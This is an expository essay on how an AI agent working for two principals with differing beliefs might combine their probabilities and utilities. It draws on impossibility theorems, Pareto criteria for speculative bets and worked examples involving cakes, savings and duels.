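Before the robot sees the cake, Ann and Ben both like the bet. If the cake turns out to be red, Ben would rather split it equally than keep to the bet, so he has a reason to hide the robot's battery until Ann agrees to renegotiate. If he can force an equal split, and Ann can do the same after a green cake, each of them expects 20 instead of 27, and they lose everything they stood to gain from the bet.

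Weaker threats do less damage. Suppose the loser can always walk away with something worth x, where x is no more than 20. To keep Ben from leaving after a red cake, the robot has to give him half the cake with probability x/20. Ben then gets x on average and Ann gets 30 − x/2. Since each is 90 percent sure of being the winner, each expects

0.9 × (30 − x/2) + 0.1 × x = 27 − 0.35x.

An exit worth 8 to the loser makes the agreement worth 2.8 less to each of them when they sign, so at that point both would gladly give up their right to leave.

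The parties have more to lose in a long arrangement. In the example with a cake every day, Ann expects 60 percent of the cakes to be red and Ben expects 40 percent. The table shows the effect of letting either of them make the weights equal again at regular intervals.

| How often they reset the weights | The most that each expects from any one of the first 50 days |
|---|---|
| Every morning | 20.0 |
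| Every week | 22.3 |
| Never | 27.9 |

Their daily disagreement is too small to support a bet on a single cake, so if the weights reset every day, they split every cake in half. A weekly reset gives one color time to build up a lead before the weights return to their starting values.

Critch's list of gaps doesn't mention renegotiation. The nearest item is about how machines learn what people want. He expects that they will have to learn it by watching people, and notes that people who know this may act so as to teach the machine. With two principals, each might pretend to care about everything. Principals who stay around can also threaten to switch the machine off.

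Ann and Ben can make the agreement harder to undo by giving the agent control of the stakes when they sign. If a trustee already holds their savings, Ben doesn't have to pay anything after he loses, and he could only back out by persuading the trustee to break the terms. This works less well for an arrangement that needs continuing effort from both of them. They can also make smaller bets, so that the loser still has enough left in the agreement to want to stay in it.

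### Separate AI systems with different priors

If principals can't agree to share one AI system, each may deploy its own. The systems will then have to deal with each other, and they may have inherited different priors about each other's intentions from their designers.

Suppose one system demands money from another and may have bound itself to carry out a threat if the other refuses. Paying would cost the target 30 and the threatened harm would do 100 in damage, so the target should pay only if it thinks the threat is more than 30 percent likely to be real. The first system assumes that the target puts this chance at 50 percent, so it expects to be paid and binds itself. But the target's designers gave it a prior of 20 percent, and it refuses. The first system then carries out the threat, the worst result for both. If both had used 50 percent, the target would have paid, and if both had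 used 20 percent, the first system would have had no reason to make the threat.

The principals could prevent this when they design the systems. They might agree on a formula for dangerous encounters that turns the evidence both systems can see into one probability. Averaging the probabilities that the systems report would be less safe, because the target would have a reason to understate how seriously it takes the threat.

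Principals who can coordinate this closely could build a single system instead, but they may find it easier to agree on a procedure for a few emergencies than on everything a joint system should do. With separate systems, they would need a shared probability only for questions like whether a threat is real. Their systems could still use different probabilities for elections and drug approvals, and bet on the outcomes.

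## The alternative of averaging beliefs and utilities separately

A robot that settles bets has to store two sets of beliefs and keep adjusting how much weight it gives each principal. Ann and Ben could ask for a simpler robot that averages their probabilities for each event and, separately, their utility functions. It would behave like a single person with moderate views. In Critch's cake example, it would put the chance of red at 50 percent and cut the cake in half, but beforehand both Ann and Ben would prefer the bet.

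The same thing happens with their savings, which the agent can divide as finely as it likes. If the averages weight Ann and Ben equally, each gets 1,650 of the 3,300 dollars whoever wins the election. The agent's opinion of the mayor's chances makes no difference, because an even split gives the largest total utility whether the mayor wins or loses. Ann and Ben both preferred the agreement that gave Ann 2,100 dollars after a win and Ben 2,200 after a loss.

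An averaging robot would also overrule people in their own affairs, even when nobody is betting against anybody else. Suppose it must choose between repairing Ben's boat, worth 10 to him if the repair works, and tidying his shed, worth 6 to him for certain. Ben thinks the repair has an 80 percent chance of working, and Ann thinks it has a 20 percent chance. The robot averages these to 50 percent, so it values the repair at 5 and tidies the shed, even though Ben wanted the repair and Ann doesn't care either way.

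Averaging causes this conflict only when the principals differ in both their probabilities and their utilities. If they have the same probabilities, averaging leaves those unchanged, and Harsanyi's theorem justifies averaging their utilities. If they have the same utility function, as with the damp wall, the Nash planner uses a weighted average of their beliefs.

### A proof for two people and two results

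Suppose the mayor can win or lose, and Ann gives a win a probability of 70 percent and Ben 40 percent. The group must have one probability for a win, π, and one utility function that does not depend on the result. It must also respect unanimity, so if Ann and Ben are both indifferent between two options, the group is too. By Harsanyi's theorem, respecting unanimity about lotteries with agreed odds makes the group's utility a weighted sum, a × Ann's utility + b × Ben's utility. Assume also that an option can change one person's utility without changing the other's.

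Now offer Ann a gain of 3 units of utility if the mayor wins and a loss of 7 if she loses, and leave Ben's utility alone. Ann expects 0.7 × 3 − 0.3 × 7 = 0, so she is indifferent, and so is Ben. The group must therefore be indifferent as well:

a × (3π − 7(1 − π)) = 0.

Either a is zero or π is 70 percent. Then offer Ben a gain of 6 if the mayor wins and a loss of 4 if she loses. He expects 0.4 × 6 − 0.6 × 4 = 0, and the same reasoning gives

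b × (6π − 4(1 − π)) = 0,

so either b is zero or π is 40 percent. Since π can't be both 70 and 40 percent, one of the weights must be zero. If it is Ben's, the group has Ann's utility function and Ann's probability, and Ann is a dictator. A compromise of 55 percent fails both tests.

Several researchers have proved more general versions. In *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values*, Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979) looked for a procedure that derives a group's beliefs only from its members' beliefs, and its utilities only from their utilities. They required the belief procedure to respect unanimity and the whole procedure to guarantee Pareto optimality. They proved that only dictatorial procedures for beliefs meet these requirements.

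In 1989, Teddy Seidenfeld, Joseph Kadane and Mark Schervish considered two people who differ in both beliefs and utilities. They found that the only expected-utility maximizers who share every strict preference the two have in common are the two people themselves. In 1995, Philippe Mongin extended Harsanyi's approach to Savage's framework. He assumed that every member of a group satisfies Savage's postulates, and found that when the members' beliefs and utilities both differ, the group generally cannot satisfy the postulates and respect unanimity without a dictator.

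### Which assumption to give up

Accepting a dictator satisfies the theorems, but then there is no compromise between the principals.

Another option is to let the group's utility function depend on what happens. In the proof, the weights a and b were the same after a win as after a loss. If they can differ, the first offer requires only that the ratio of π times Ann's weight after a win to (1 − π) times her weight after a loss be 7 to 3. The corresponding ratio for Ben is 4 to 6. If they start with equal weights, Ann's weight divided by Ben's is then 7/4 after a win and 1/2 after a loss. These are the Bayes factors, so this option leads to Critch's weight-shifting rule (his fictional coin is one way to describe it).

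The drawback is that the group no longer has a definite belief, because its choices depend only on each probability multiplied by the weights that go with it. A robot with a probability of 55 percent and one set of weights would make the same choices as a robot with a probability of 10 percent and much larger weights after a win, so Ann and Ben couldn't tell from its behavior what probability it assigns to the mayor winning. Dietrich's *Fully Bayesian Aggregation* (2021) cites Mongin's 1998 paper on state-dependent utility as an early sign that such a group can respect every unanimous preference, although others cite it for further impossibility results.

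*Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty* (Pivato and Tchouante, 2022) describes a more radical response by Yves Sprumont. He keeps the full unanimity requirement and works directly from people's preferences, without separating beliefs from tastes. The group's decisions are then no longer consistent with maximizing expected utility.

Respecting unanimous preferences is a little easier when principals commit only to a range of probabilities. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) considers people who prefer one option to another only if it is better under every probability in their range. When their tastes are diverse enough, a group that respects unanimity can give all of them positive weight only if their ranges overlap. Ann's range of 50 to 80 percent overlaps with Ben's range of 30 to 60 percent, but that overlap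 is also why there was no bet on the mayor that both would take. If people also regard some probabilities in their range as more plausible than others, the most plausible ones have to overlap, which is a harder condition to meet.

### The duel

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, gave up the requirement to respect every unanimous preference. In their example, two gentlemen have agreed to fight a duel, and either can still back down. Each gives a utility of 1 to winning, 0 to calling off the duel and −5 to losing, which is fatal. Each prefers to fight if he thinks his chance of winning is above 5/6, or about 83 percent. If each is 85 percent sure that he will win, each has an expected utility of 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 5 = 0.10 from fighting, so both prefer to fight.

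Whoever wins, the two utilities add up to −4. An agent that weighted the men's utilities equally would therefore call off the duel, whatever probability it used, while an agent that respected every unanimous preference would let it go ahead. Mongin calls this kind of agreement *spurious unanimity*. The men agree only because their opposed tastes and opposed beliefs cancel out, and they can't both be 85 percent likely to win. Gilboa and his co-authors argue only that society shouldn't use the men's agreement to justify the duel, not that the duel shouldn't take place.

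They credit a similar example to Howard Raiffa. In 1968 he imagined experts who all prefer one option, although their average utilities and average probabilities favor another, and he thought it correct to follow the averages. He later advised negotiators to trade on differences in their forecasts. The two pieces of advice are easy to reconcile, because a decision-maker who consults experts wants their best combined judgment and has no obligation to them, whereas negotiators have interests of their own and can refuse a deal.

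### What follows from a weaker unanimity condition

Gilboa and colleagues apply unanimity only to lotteries, which they define as options for which everyone agrees on the probability of each possible outcome. Their *restricted Pareto condition* requires the group to be indifferent between two lotteries whenever every member is. The condition doesn't apply to the duel, because the men disagree about who will probably win.

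The theorem assumes that the members and the group all maximize expected utility and that events can be divided as finely as one likes. The restricted condition then holds if and only if, for every event E,

group's probability of E = m₁p₁(E) + m₂p₂(E) + … + mₙpₙ(E), with the m's adding up to 1,

and the group's utility function is also a weighted sum of the members' utility functions, apart from a constant. The two sets of weights are independent of each other. Ann could have most of the say over beliefs and Ben most of the say over goals.

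A condition about agreed probabilities determines what the group believes about disputed events. The proof starts with an event that every member thinks has a 50 percent chance. Each member is indifferent between getting a prize if the event happens and getting the same prize if it doesn't. The group must therefore be indifferent too, which means it must also give the event a 50 percent chance.

Suppose Ann gives both the mayor's victory and a wet summer a probability of 70 percent, and Ben gives both 40 percent. Suppose the group gives the victory 60 percent and the wet summer 50 percent. A prize is won if a fair coin lands heads and the mayor wins, or if it lands tails and the summer is dry. Ann's probability of the prize is 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 50 percent, and Ben's is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 50 percent. The group's would be 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 55 percent, which the first step rules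 out. The group must therefore give the two events the same probability, so its probability for any event depends only on Ann's and Ben's probabilities for that event. Similar mixtures show that it is a weighted sum of theirs. Once the group agrees with its members about lotteries, Harsanyi's theorem implies that its utility is a weighted sum of their utilities.

The theorem barely restricts the weights. Without stronger conditions, they may be negative, or one member may have all the weight. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) shows that if a group satisfies suitable unanimity conditions only approximately, its belief is still close to a weighted average of the members' beliefs.

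The restricted condition excludes more than duels. Ann and Ben disagree about whether the boat repair would work, so the repair isn't a lottery either, and the robot may tidy the shed instead. But no opposed beliefs cancel out here, because Ann has no stake in the boat. Someone who dislikes duels could still reasonably want the robot to follow Ben's judgment about his own boat.

Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, limit separate averaging in another way. They recommend it for decisions that a country has to make as a whole, such as whether to build nuclear power plants or wage a war, but think it is not very relevant where people can decide for themselves. Ann and Ben's robot is between these cases. It makes one decision for both of them, but they have to agree to buy it, and each can compare it with a robot that takes bets.

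### Averaging again after the evidence

The theorem describes a group at one moment, so it doesn't determine how the average should change when evidence arrives. The agent could average the principals' beliefs once and then update the average by Bayes' rule. Or it could let each principal update first and then average the updated beliefs with the same weights.

Dietrich uses another duel to show that the results can differ. The first man has the same utilities as before, but the second is reckless and gives his own death a utility of 0 instead of −5. There are three possibilities.

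| | First man is stronger | Second man is stronger | Second man has a better weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| First man's probabilities | 85% | 5% | 10% |
| Second man's probabilities | 15% | 15% | 70% |

The second man would win in the last two cases. With equal weights, the group has a utility of 0.5 if the first man wins and −2 if the second does, and it values the duel at −0.75. Then everyone learns that the second man doesn't have a better weapon.

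| How the group responds | Its probability that the first man is stronger | Its value for the duel |
|---|---|---|
| It updates its earlier average | 83% | 0.08 |
| It averages the men's updated beliefs | 72% | −0.19 |

Before the news, the group would have planned to allow the duel if the weapon turned out to be ordinary. If it averages again after the news, it abandons this plan, even though the plan already covered this case. Dietrich points out that someone could exploit such a group with a series of bets that together guarantee it a loss.

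The group that updates its earlier average avoids the problem because its weights on the two men's beliefs change with predictive success. The first man gave the news a probability of 90 percent and the second gave it 30 percent, so the Bayes factor is 3 and the weights change from 50 and 50 to 75 and 25. If both had given it the same probability, the weights would not have changed and the two methods would have agreed. The weights on their utilities stay fixed, unlike under Critch's rule. If Ann predicts the colors of the cakes better than Ben, an averaging robot's beliefs about the cakes will move toward hers, but it won't give her more cake for having predicted better.

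### Geometric averaging

Dietrich prefers another solution, *geometric averaging*, the logarithmic pooling mentioned earlier. With two people and equal weights, it takes the square root of the product of their probabilities for each possibility, then rescales the results so that they sum to one. In the duel, this gives an 80 percent chance that the first man is stronger and a value of 0.01, whether the group averages before or after the news.

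The order doesn't matter because Bayes' rule only rescales the remaining probabilities. When the two men rule out the better weapon, the first divides his remaining probabilities by 0.9 and the second divides his by 0.3. Each divisor affects all the remaining possibilities equally, so it cancels when the agent rescales. But these divisors are the probabilities that the two men gave to the news, so the method ignores who predicted it better.

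Dietrich's theorem has three main premises: the group updates by Bayes' rule when everyone learns the same thing, its preferences depend continuously on those of its members, and it must respect unanimous indifference only when the members share all their beliefs. The last premise is even weaker than the restricted Pareto condition. These premises hold if and only if the group uses a weighted arithmetic average of utilities and a weighted geometric average of beliefs. The weights may depend on what the members want but not on what they believe, so they don't change according to how well each member predicts. The theorem fails when there are exactly two possible states.

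This is a serious drawback for an agent that works for years. In the example with a cake every day, Ann is certain that each cake has a 60 percent chance of being red, and Ben is certain that the chance is 40 percent. Suppose 30 of the first 50 cakes are red. A robot that averaged their beliefs arithmetically at the start and kept updating now gives the next cake an almost 60 percent chance of being red. If it instead averaged geometrically over the possible sequences of colors, it considers every sequence equally likely, so it still puts the chance at 50 percent, and would do so even after 5,000 cakes.

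Dietrich's theorem doesn't apply to the robot that learns, because it covers only rules that use only the members' current beliefs. He notes that ordinary averaging violates Bayes' rule even if its weights depend on those beliefs, unless one person gets all the weight. Averaging once and then updating works because its weights depend on past predictions, which nobody can infer from current beliefs alone.

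Geometric averaging can also contradict a probability that everyone shares. Suppose the damp in the cottage may also come from a leaking pipe.

| | Roof | Ground | Pipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 81% | 1% | 18% |
| Ben | 1% | 81% | 18% |
| Ordinary average | 41% | 41% | 18% |
| Geometric average | 25% | 25% | 50% |

Ann and Ben both give the pipe a probability of 18 percent, but the geometric average is 50 percent. If the agent treated roof and ground as a single possibility, "not the pipe", the average would be 18 percent again, so the agent's belief depends on how finely someone divided the possibilities. Dietrich accepts that ordinary averaging doesn't have this defect in theory, but replies that no method is stable in practice, because people change their own beliefs when someone points out further possibilities.

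The 50 percent may be more reasonable than it looks, though. Ann is nearly sure that it isn't the ground, and Ben is nearly sure that it isn't the roof. If both have good reasons, only the pipe remains. Dietrich calls a unanimous preference *indirectly spurious* if it rests on a shared belief that people hold for conflicting reasons, and he objects that the restricted Pareto condition still respects such preferences.

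*Bayesian social aggregation* (2024), the published version of Pivato and Tchouante's paper, raises a related problem about private information. Suppose Ann's and Ben's 1 percents are actually zeros, because Ann has had the ground surveyed and Ben has inspected the roof. Together they know the pipe is the cause, but the restricted condition would still hold the group to their separate 18 percent. Anyone who knows their beliefs well enough to apply the condition can combine the two zeros. The obvious remedy for Ann and Ben is to share their information before any averaging.

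### Leaving the group's beliefs open

Pivato and Tchouante question whether one theorem should determine how to average both beliefs and utilities. How much each person's wishes should count is an ethical question, while what to believe is a factual one, so a good method for combining forecasts may not be fair when used to combine interests.

The paper's unanimity condition applies only to events on which people with very different beliefs nearly agree. For example, Ann and Ben disagree about who will win the election, but both would put the chance that the winner's vote total is odd at about 50 percent. The paper considers sequences of events on which such agreement becomes closer and closer. Applying the condition to prospects that depend on these events is enough to make the group's utility a weighted sum of its members' utilities, and it doesn't restrict the group's beliefs.

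In *Bayesian social aggregation with accumulating evidence*, Pivato (2022) proves a similar result for a setting where evidence accumulates over time. People start with different beliefs about the laws that govern events and update those beliefs as they observe more. The group has to respect only those unanimous preferences that remain stable in the long run. It must then maximize a weighted sum of its members' utilities, but its beliefs need only satisfy a weak compatibility condition with theirs. The theorem therefore does not prescribe weights for averaging beliefs, whether fixed or changing over time.

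An agent built this way could take its probabilities from whichever forecaster has the best record, even one who is neither Ann nor Ben. It would probably make better predictions than an agent that averages Ann's and Ben's probabilities.

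## Whether gains that rest on disagreement are real gains

The economists Joe Stiglitz and Bob Wilson (the Robert Wilson who studied syndicates) once argued about what was inside a pillow. Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong (2012), in *A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs*, retell the story with numbers. Stiglitz is 90 percent sure that the filling is natural down, Wilson is 90 percent sure that it is synthetic, and they bet 100 dollars on it. They can find out only by cutting the pillow open, which destroys it, so they agree to split the 50 dollars that a new one costs. Each expects to gain

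0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 100 − 25 = 55 dollars.

They expect a combined gain of 110 dollars before they cut the pillow, but afterwards one is 75 dollars richer and the other is 125 dollars poorer.

The bet is an improvement for both parties when each judges it by its own probabilities, which is the convention used so far. Economists disagree about whether such a gain is worth having.

### Consent and its limits

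The case for counting such gains is that both sides want the bet. When Ann buys her ticket on the mayor, she and Ben each know that the other disagrees. Nobody has forced them, and the bet harms nobody else. Duffie (2014), in *Challenges to a Policy Treatment of Speculative Trading Motivated by Differences in Beliefs*, asks what could justify stopping two investors in this position. He finds the Pareto criterion more persuasive than the principles that would overrule the investors. He also regards a person's probabilities as a matter of taste. On this view, an agent that refuses to settle Ann and Ben's bets replaces their judgment with someone else's.

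The philosopher and economist Philippe Mongin denied that society should prefer something just because everyone prefers it. When people agree on a choice but not on the reasons for it, their unanimity is spurious, like that of the two men who wanted to fight a duel. In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, Mongin (2015) objects that the Pareto principle treats this case the same as agreement on both the choice and the reasons, and argues that spurious unanimity is no defense of a choice. The obituary *Philippe Mongin* gives the example of two sides that agree to go to war because each is confident of winning.

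Spurious unanimity can arise even among people who aren't enemies. In *A Case for Incomplete Markets*, Blume, Cogley and colleagues (2015) imagine that the town of Ithaca, New York, is considering an expensive renovation of its pedestrian mall. Half the town supports the plan because they think it will bring crowds of tourists and their money. The other half supports it because they think it will make the center more pleasant without bringing crowds. After enough public meetings, everyone knows that half the town will be unhappy with the result, and they disagree only about which half. If there were ten equal groups, each sure of a different result that would benefit it alone, the whole town could vote for a plan that nine tenths of it would regret.

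Blume and colleagues also argue that beliefs aren't tastes. If Ben knew the true probabilities, he would adopt them and think his earlier choices had been mistakes. He couldn't discover in the same way that his liking for strawberries was a mistake. People also argue about probabilities and sometimes persuade each other, as Gilboa and colleagues point out in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*. Someone who takes this side needs to know only that Stiglitz and Wilson can't both be right about the pillow, not who is wrong.

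### One shared belief under which everyone gains

Gilboa and colleagues keep the usual requirement that everyone prefers the change, and add a second one. Call a party *involved* in a change from arrangement g to arrangement f if the change matters to that party in at least one possible state of the world. Then f *no-betting-Pareto dominates* g if

1. every involved party expects more utility from f than from g by its own probabilities, and
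2. there is some single set of probabilities by which every involved party would expect more utility from f than from g.

The probabilities in the second condition can be anything at all, and nobody has to believe them.

The pillow bet fails the test because there is no probability of natural down at which both men would expect to gain. If Stiglitz and Wilson both set that probability at p, Stiglitz would expect 200p − 125 dollars and Wilson 75 − 200p. Stiglitz therefore expects to gain only if p is above 62.5 percent, and Wilson only if it is below 37.5 percent. More generally, Gilboa and colleagues prove that no bet over money can pass the test when the people involved start without risk.

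A trade between people with different beliefs can still pass the test if they have another reason to trade. In one of the paper's examples, Agnes has an idea for a company that will either make 10 million dollars or lose the 1 million it takes to start. She is 90 percent sure of success but won't risk her own money. Barry, who runs a venture capital fund and doesn't mind risk, gives it only a 30 percent chance, and he puts up the million in return for half the profit. If they both believed Barry's 30 percent, he would expect 0.3 × 5 − 0.7 × 1 = 0.8 million and she would expect 1.5 million, so the deal doesn't depend on their disagreement.

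A change from g to f fails the second condition exactly when some set of weights on the involved parties' utilities makes the weighted total no higher under f than under g in every state. In the cake example, equal weights show that the bet on the color fails, because it produces a total utility of 30 whatever the color, while cutting the cake in half produces 40.

### Every average of the parties' beliefs

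A bet that fails this test doesn't count as worse than no bet. Stiglitz and Wilson both prefer to cut the pillow, so leaving it alone can't dominate cutting it. Brunnermeier and colleagues wanted a criterion that could say the bet is a bad one. They assume that the true probabilities lie somewhere between the parties' beliefs, and they judge by every weighted average of these,

h × p₁ + (1 − h) × p₂, with h anywhere from 0 to 1.

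Their criterion is *belief-neutral*, meaning that it doesn't depend on which of these averages is correct. It has two versions:

- Fix some weights on the parties' utilities. One arrangement is *belief-neutral inferior* to another if its weighted total of expected utilities is no higher by any of the averages, and lower by at least one.
- Without fixed weights, an arrangement is *belief-neutral Pareto inefficient* if, by every one of the averages, some alternative would make one party better off and nobody worse off. The alternative can be a different one for each average.

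With equal weights, the pillow bet is inferior to no bet because Stiglitz and Wilson always lose 50 dollars between them. It is also inefficient. By Stiglitz's probabilities, the bet transfers an average of 80 dollars from Wilson to him. If Wilson handed over 80 dollars and they left the pillow alone, each would be 25 dollars better off. By Wilson's probabilities, the same is true of a payment from Stiglitz to Wilson.

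The table applies the no-betting test and the first belief-neutral version, with equal weights, to some of Ann and Ben's agreements.

| Agreement | Alternative | Is there a shared belief by which both gain? | Total utility by every average of their beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Color decides who gets the cake | Half each | No | Lower |
| Election decides how to divide the savings | Half each | No | Lower |
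| Election decides who chooses the repairs | A coin decides | No | The same |
| Moisture meter decides the repair | Leave the wall damp | Yes, any belief | Higher |

The cake bet fails the second belief-neutral version too. By Ann's probabilities, the bet is worth 27 to her and 3 to Ben. A robot that ignored the color, gave Ann the whole cake with probability 0.8 and otherwise cut it in half would give Ann 28 and Ben 4, both higher than under the bet.

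In the savings example, the loss comes from risk. At a probability of 55 percent, halfway between Ann's and Ben's, each receives 1,650 dollars on average from the bet, the same amount that an even split would give them for certain.

The third agreement in the table only moves a fixed benefit from one person to the other, and neither minds risk. They cannot both gain under any shared belief, but nothing is lost either. The no-betting test therefore gives more support than the belief-neutral test to someone who objects to such bets on principle.

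The moisture meter passes both tests because it gains 0.1 whether the damp comes from the roof or the ground. (It isn't belief-neutral efficient, though. By Ann's probabilities, both of them would do even better if they repaired the roof at once.)

Both tests compare two arrangements, so the result depends on which alternative is used. In the sale of the drug company, the owner and the buyer could add a bet to their earn-out, so that the buyer pays 470 million dollars at the sale and 600 million on approval. Compared with no sale, this deal passes the no-betting test, because both sides gain at any shared probability of approval between 30 and 80 percent. Compared with the plain earn-out, it fails, because the added terms only move money from one side to the other. Two parties who want to bet can therefore pass the test by attaching the bet to a good enough deal.

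### Letting an irrelevant color choose the repair

Suppose Ann and Ben have no moisture meter, but their robot is about to receive a cake. Ann is still 80 percent sure that the damp comes from the roof, and she is 90 percent sure the cake will be red. Ben is 80 percent sure that the damp comes from the ground, and he is 90 percent sure the cake will be green. Both know that the cake's color has nothing to do with the damp. They agree to repair the roof if the cake is red and the ground if it is green.

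Ann expects 0.4 from the roof repair and −1.4 from the ground repair, so she values this rule at 0.9 × 0.4 − 0.1 × 1.4 = 0.22. Ben also values it at 0.22. Both prefer it to the damp wall and to the moisture meter, which was worth 0.1.

This rule passes the no-betting test, which requires a single set of probabilities by which both parties gain. Ann's probabilities meet this requirement because Ben has the same utilities as she does. Whenever the parties have identical utilities and each prefers a change by their own probabilities, both gain by either party's probabilities, so any change that meets the first condition also meets the second.

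The rule also passes the belief-neutral test when compared with leaving the wall damp. It is worth 0.22 to Ann and 0.22 to Ben under either person's beliefs, so it is worth the same to each under any average of those beliefs. The table shows how this can happen even though the color is irrelevant.

| | Ann | Ben | Equal average of their beliefs | Color and damp averaged separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
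| Red cake, damp from the roof | 72% | 2% | 37% | 25% |
| Red cake, damp from the ground | 18% | 8% | 13% | 25% |
| Green cake, damp from the roof | 8% | 18% | 13% | 25% |
| Green cake, damp from the ground | 2% | 72% | 37% | 25% |
| Value of the rule | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.22 | −0.5 |

In the third column of percentages, a red cake raises the probability that the roof is the source of the damp from 50 to 74 percent, although neither Ann nor Ben believes that the color is evidence about the damp. The link appears only because the average combines a person who expects a red cake and damp from the roof with a person who expects a green cake and damp from the ground.

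We could instead average their opinions about the color and the damp separately, and treat the two questions as independent, as both of them do. Each average is 50 percent, so each of the four combinations has a probability of 25 percent, and the rule is worth −0.5, the same as tossing a coin between the repairs. Geometric averaging, which Dietrich prefers, gives the same four probabilities.

I think −0.5 is the better verdict. If the cake has a chance r of being red, the rule is worth 3r − 2 when the roof is the cause and 1 − 3r when the ground is. These values add up to −1 for any r, so the rule can't produce a gain in both cases, whereas the meter does. Ann and Ben have unknowingly bet on the color, and they will share the loss rather than pass it between them. Mongin's objection covers this case because they accept the rule for opposing reasons, but a test only for people profiting at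 each other's expense will miss it.

### Which beliefs may justify a trade

The freedom to pick any shared belief causes another problem. *Belief-Consistent-Pareto Dominance* (Qu 2017) varies the pillow story so that Alice and Bob agree there is a 10 percent chance that the pillow is a limited edition filled with goose down. Alice thinks the filling is probably polyester, and Bob thinks it is probably ordinary feathers.

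| Filling | Alice's probability | Bob's probability | Alice gets | Bob gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goose down | 10% | 10% | $30 | $30 |
| Ordinary feathers | 10% | 80% | −$100 | $10 |
| Polyester | 80% | 10% | $10 | −$100 |

Each party expects to gain one dollar, so both want the bet. The bet passes the no-betting test because both would also expect to gain if they shared a belief of 70 percent for goose down, 20 for feathers and 10 for polyester. But both know that the probability of goose down is only 10 percent. If the shared belief has to match that figure, their combined expected loss is 75 dollars, so at least one of them must expect to lose.

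Qu therefore requires the shared belief to match the parties' probabilities for every event on which they agree. Gilboa and colleagues allow any shared belief because, when two people disagree, at least one of them must be wrong, and then both may be wrong about what they agree on too. They admit that one could make a bad trade pass their test by adding a state of the world in which it brings everyone "eternal bliss", even if everyone gives that state a probability of zero. They conclude that anyone who uses the test must take care over which states to include. Their version is easier for a regulator to use because it requires knowing only the parties' utilities, whereas Qu's also requires knowing their beliefs.

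Qu's restriction seems right when the agreed figure comes from good evidence, as with the limited edition. It is harder to defend when two people happen to share a hunch. It also doesn't solve the problem of the irrelevant color, because Ann's beliefs automatically match whatever she and Ben agree on.

### Can anyone tell why people trade?

Even with a good definition, regulators would need to be able to tell insurance from gambling in practice. The economists Eric Posner and Glen Weyl have proposed an agency that would approve a new financial product only if people were likely to use it more for insurance than for gambling. Duffie doubts that officials could tell the difference.

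Suppose an official asks Ann why she wants a ticket that pays if the mayor wins. She can answer that she is insuring herself against the higher taxes she would owe after a win. Duffie finds that, in a standard model of investors, a difference in their average forecasts leads to exactly the trades that a hidden exposure to risk would cause. Ann could even say that money matters more to her after a win, and none of her choices could prove her wrong.

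The same problem arises with professional traders. A *market maker* buys from clients who want to sell quickly, taking on risk in the hope of a profit. American law bans banks from speculating but exempts market making and hedging, even though market making looks much like speculation from the outside. On an anonymous exchange, where a computer matches each order with many others, nobody may know who is trading with whom.

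Gilboa and colleagues suggest a narrower use for their test, in firms that manage other people's money. A regulator could decide how cautious a pension fund should be. If the fund and a bank proposed a large trade, they would have to name one set of probabilities under which both would gain. The regulator would not have to measure beliefs, but would still need to know what risks each side already bears, which is more realistic for a fund that must publish its holdings than for Ann.

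Duffie grants that harm to third parties can justify intervention, for instance if speculation might bring down a large bank. He is also open to special rules for gambling addicts. But he sees no clear reason to protect an ordinary investor from trading on a disagreement. An investor who thinks share prices are about to crash needs someone to bet against, and society may not know which of them is right.

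An agent with two principals has an easier task than a regulator, because the principals can tell it their beliefs and utilities when they choose its policy. They could lie, but the agent doesn't have to guess their motives from their trades.

### What restrictions might save

Blume and colleagues prove that when two risk-averse people disagree about probabilities, an arrangement that leaves both of them something and is Pareto optimal by their own beliefs cannot be Pareto optimal if the same probabilities are used for both people. This holds even if those probabilities are the true ones and one of the two people already believes them.

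In the savings example, Ann and Ben would both have done better on average with an even split than with their bet if the mayor's true chance of winning was between about 47 and 63 percent. Outside that range, one of them did better with the bet than with an even split, but some other division that ignored the election would still have been better for both than the bet.

Blume and colleagues estimate how much harm betting can do by simulating two groups of people who share a fixed total income. In each period, one group earns a third of the income and the other earns two thirds. The groups can insure each other against bad periods, but they can also bet on which group will have them. Each group's estimate of its chances of a bad period may be off by several percentage points. The researchers calculate lifetime utility with the true probabilities and look for the beliefs that leave the worse-off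 group with the lowest utility. If each group always consumed half of the income, its lifetime utility would be −2.

| What people can trade | Worst case when the true chance is 50% | Worst case when it may be anywhere from 45 to 55% |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | −2.139 | −2.545 |
| Everything, with a transaction tax | −2.079 | −2.234 |
| Everything, but with debts of at most two years' income | −2.083 | −2.121 |
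| Only safe loans | −2.011 | −2.084 |

In these worst cases, a ban on everything except safe loans is worth as much to the worse-off group as a permanent rise in consumption of about 6 percent, or 22 percent when the true chance is also uncertain. The best debt limit is 36 percent of a year's income. People with correct beliefs would borrow 33 percent to insure themselves, so this limit leaves almost no room for bets.

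These figures come from a search for the worst case, and they depend on how far people's estimates may be from the truth. If everyone's estimate is within a percentage point of the truth, unrestricted trade does better than loans alone. Incomes in the model are also fixed, so restrictions can't discourage anyone from working or investing. Blume and colleagues consider this the most important limitation of their analysis.

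Some evidence suggests that real people lose money this way. Brunnermeier and colleagues cite a study of American households with brokerage accounts, whose investments trailed the market by an average of 1.5 percent a year, mostly because of trading costs. The households that traded most trailed by more than 5 percent. Individual investors in Taiwan lost the equivalent of 2.2 percent of national income a year by trading. Some of these people surely traded because they needed cash or wanted to spread their risks, but the most active fifth of the American investors replaced their holdings about two and a half times a year, which is hard to explain without speculation.

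### What betting is good for

A bet can be useful to people who have no part in it. If Ann and Ben trade their ticket at 55 dollars, their neighbors learn something about the mayor's chances. Share prices similarly help people decide which companies deserve more capital, and speculators who expect to profit have a reason to look for information that improves those prices. Duffie says that Posner and Weyl accept this and would not want to suppress speculation based on research. But an official would have to separate it from speculation based on opinion, which is difficult because traders who have done some research usually have opinions too.

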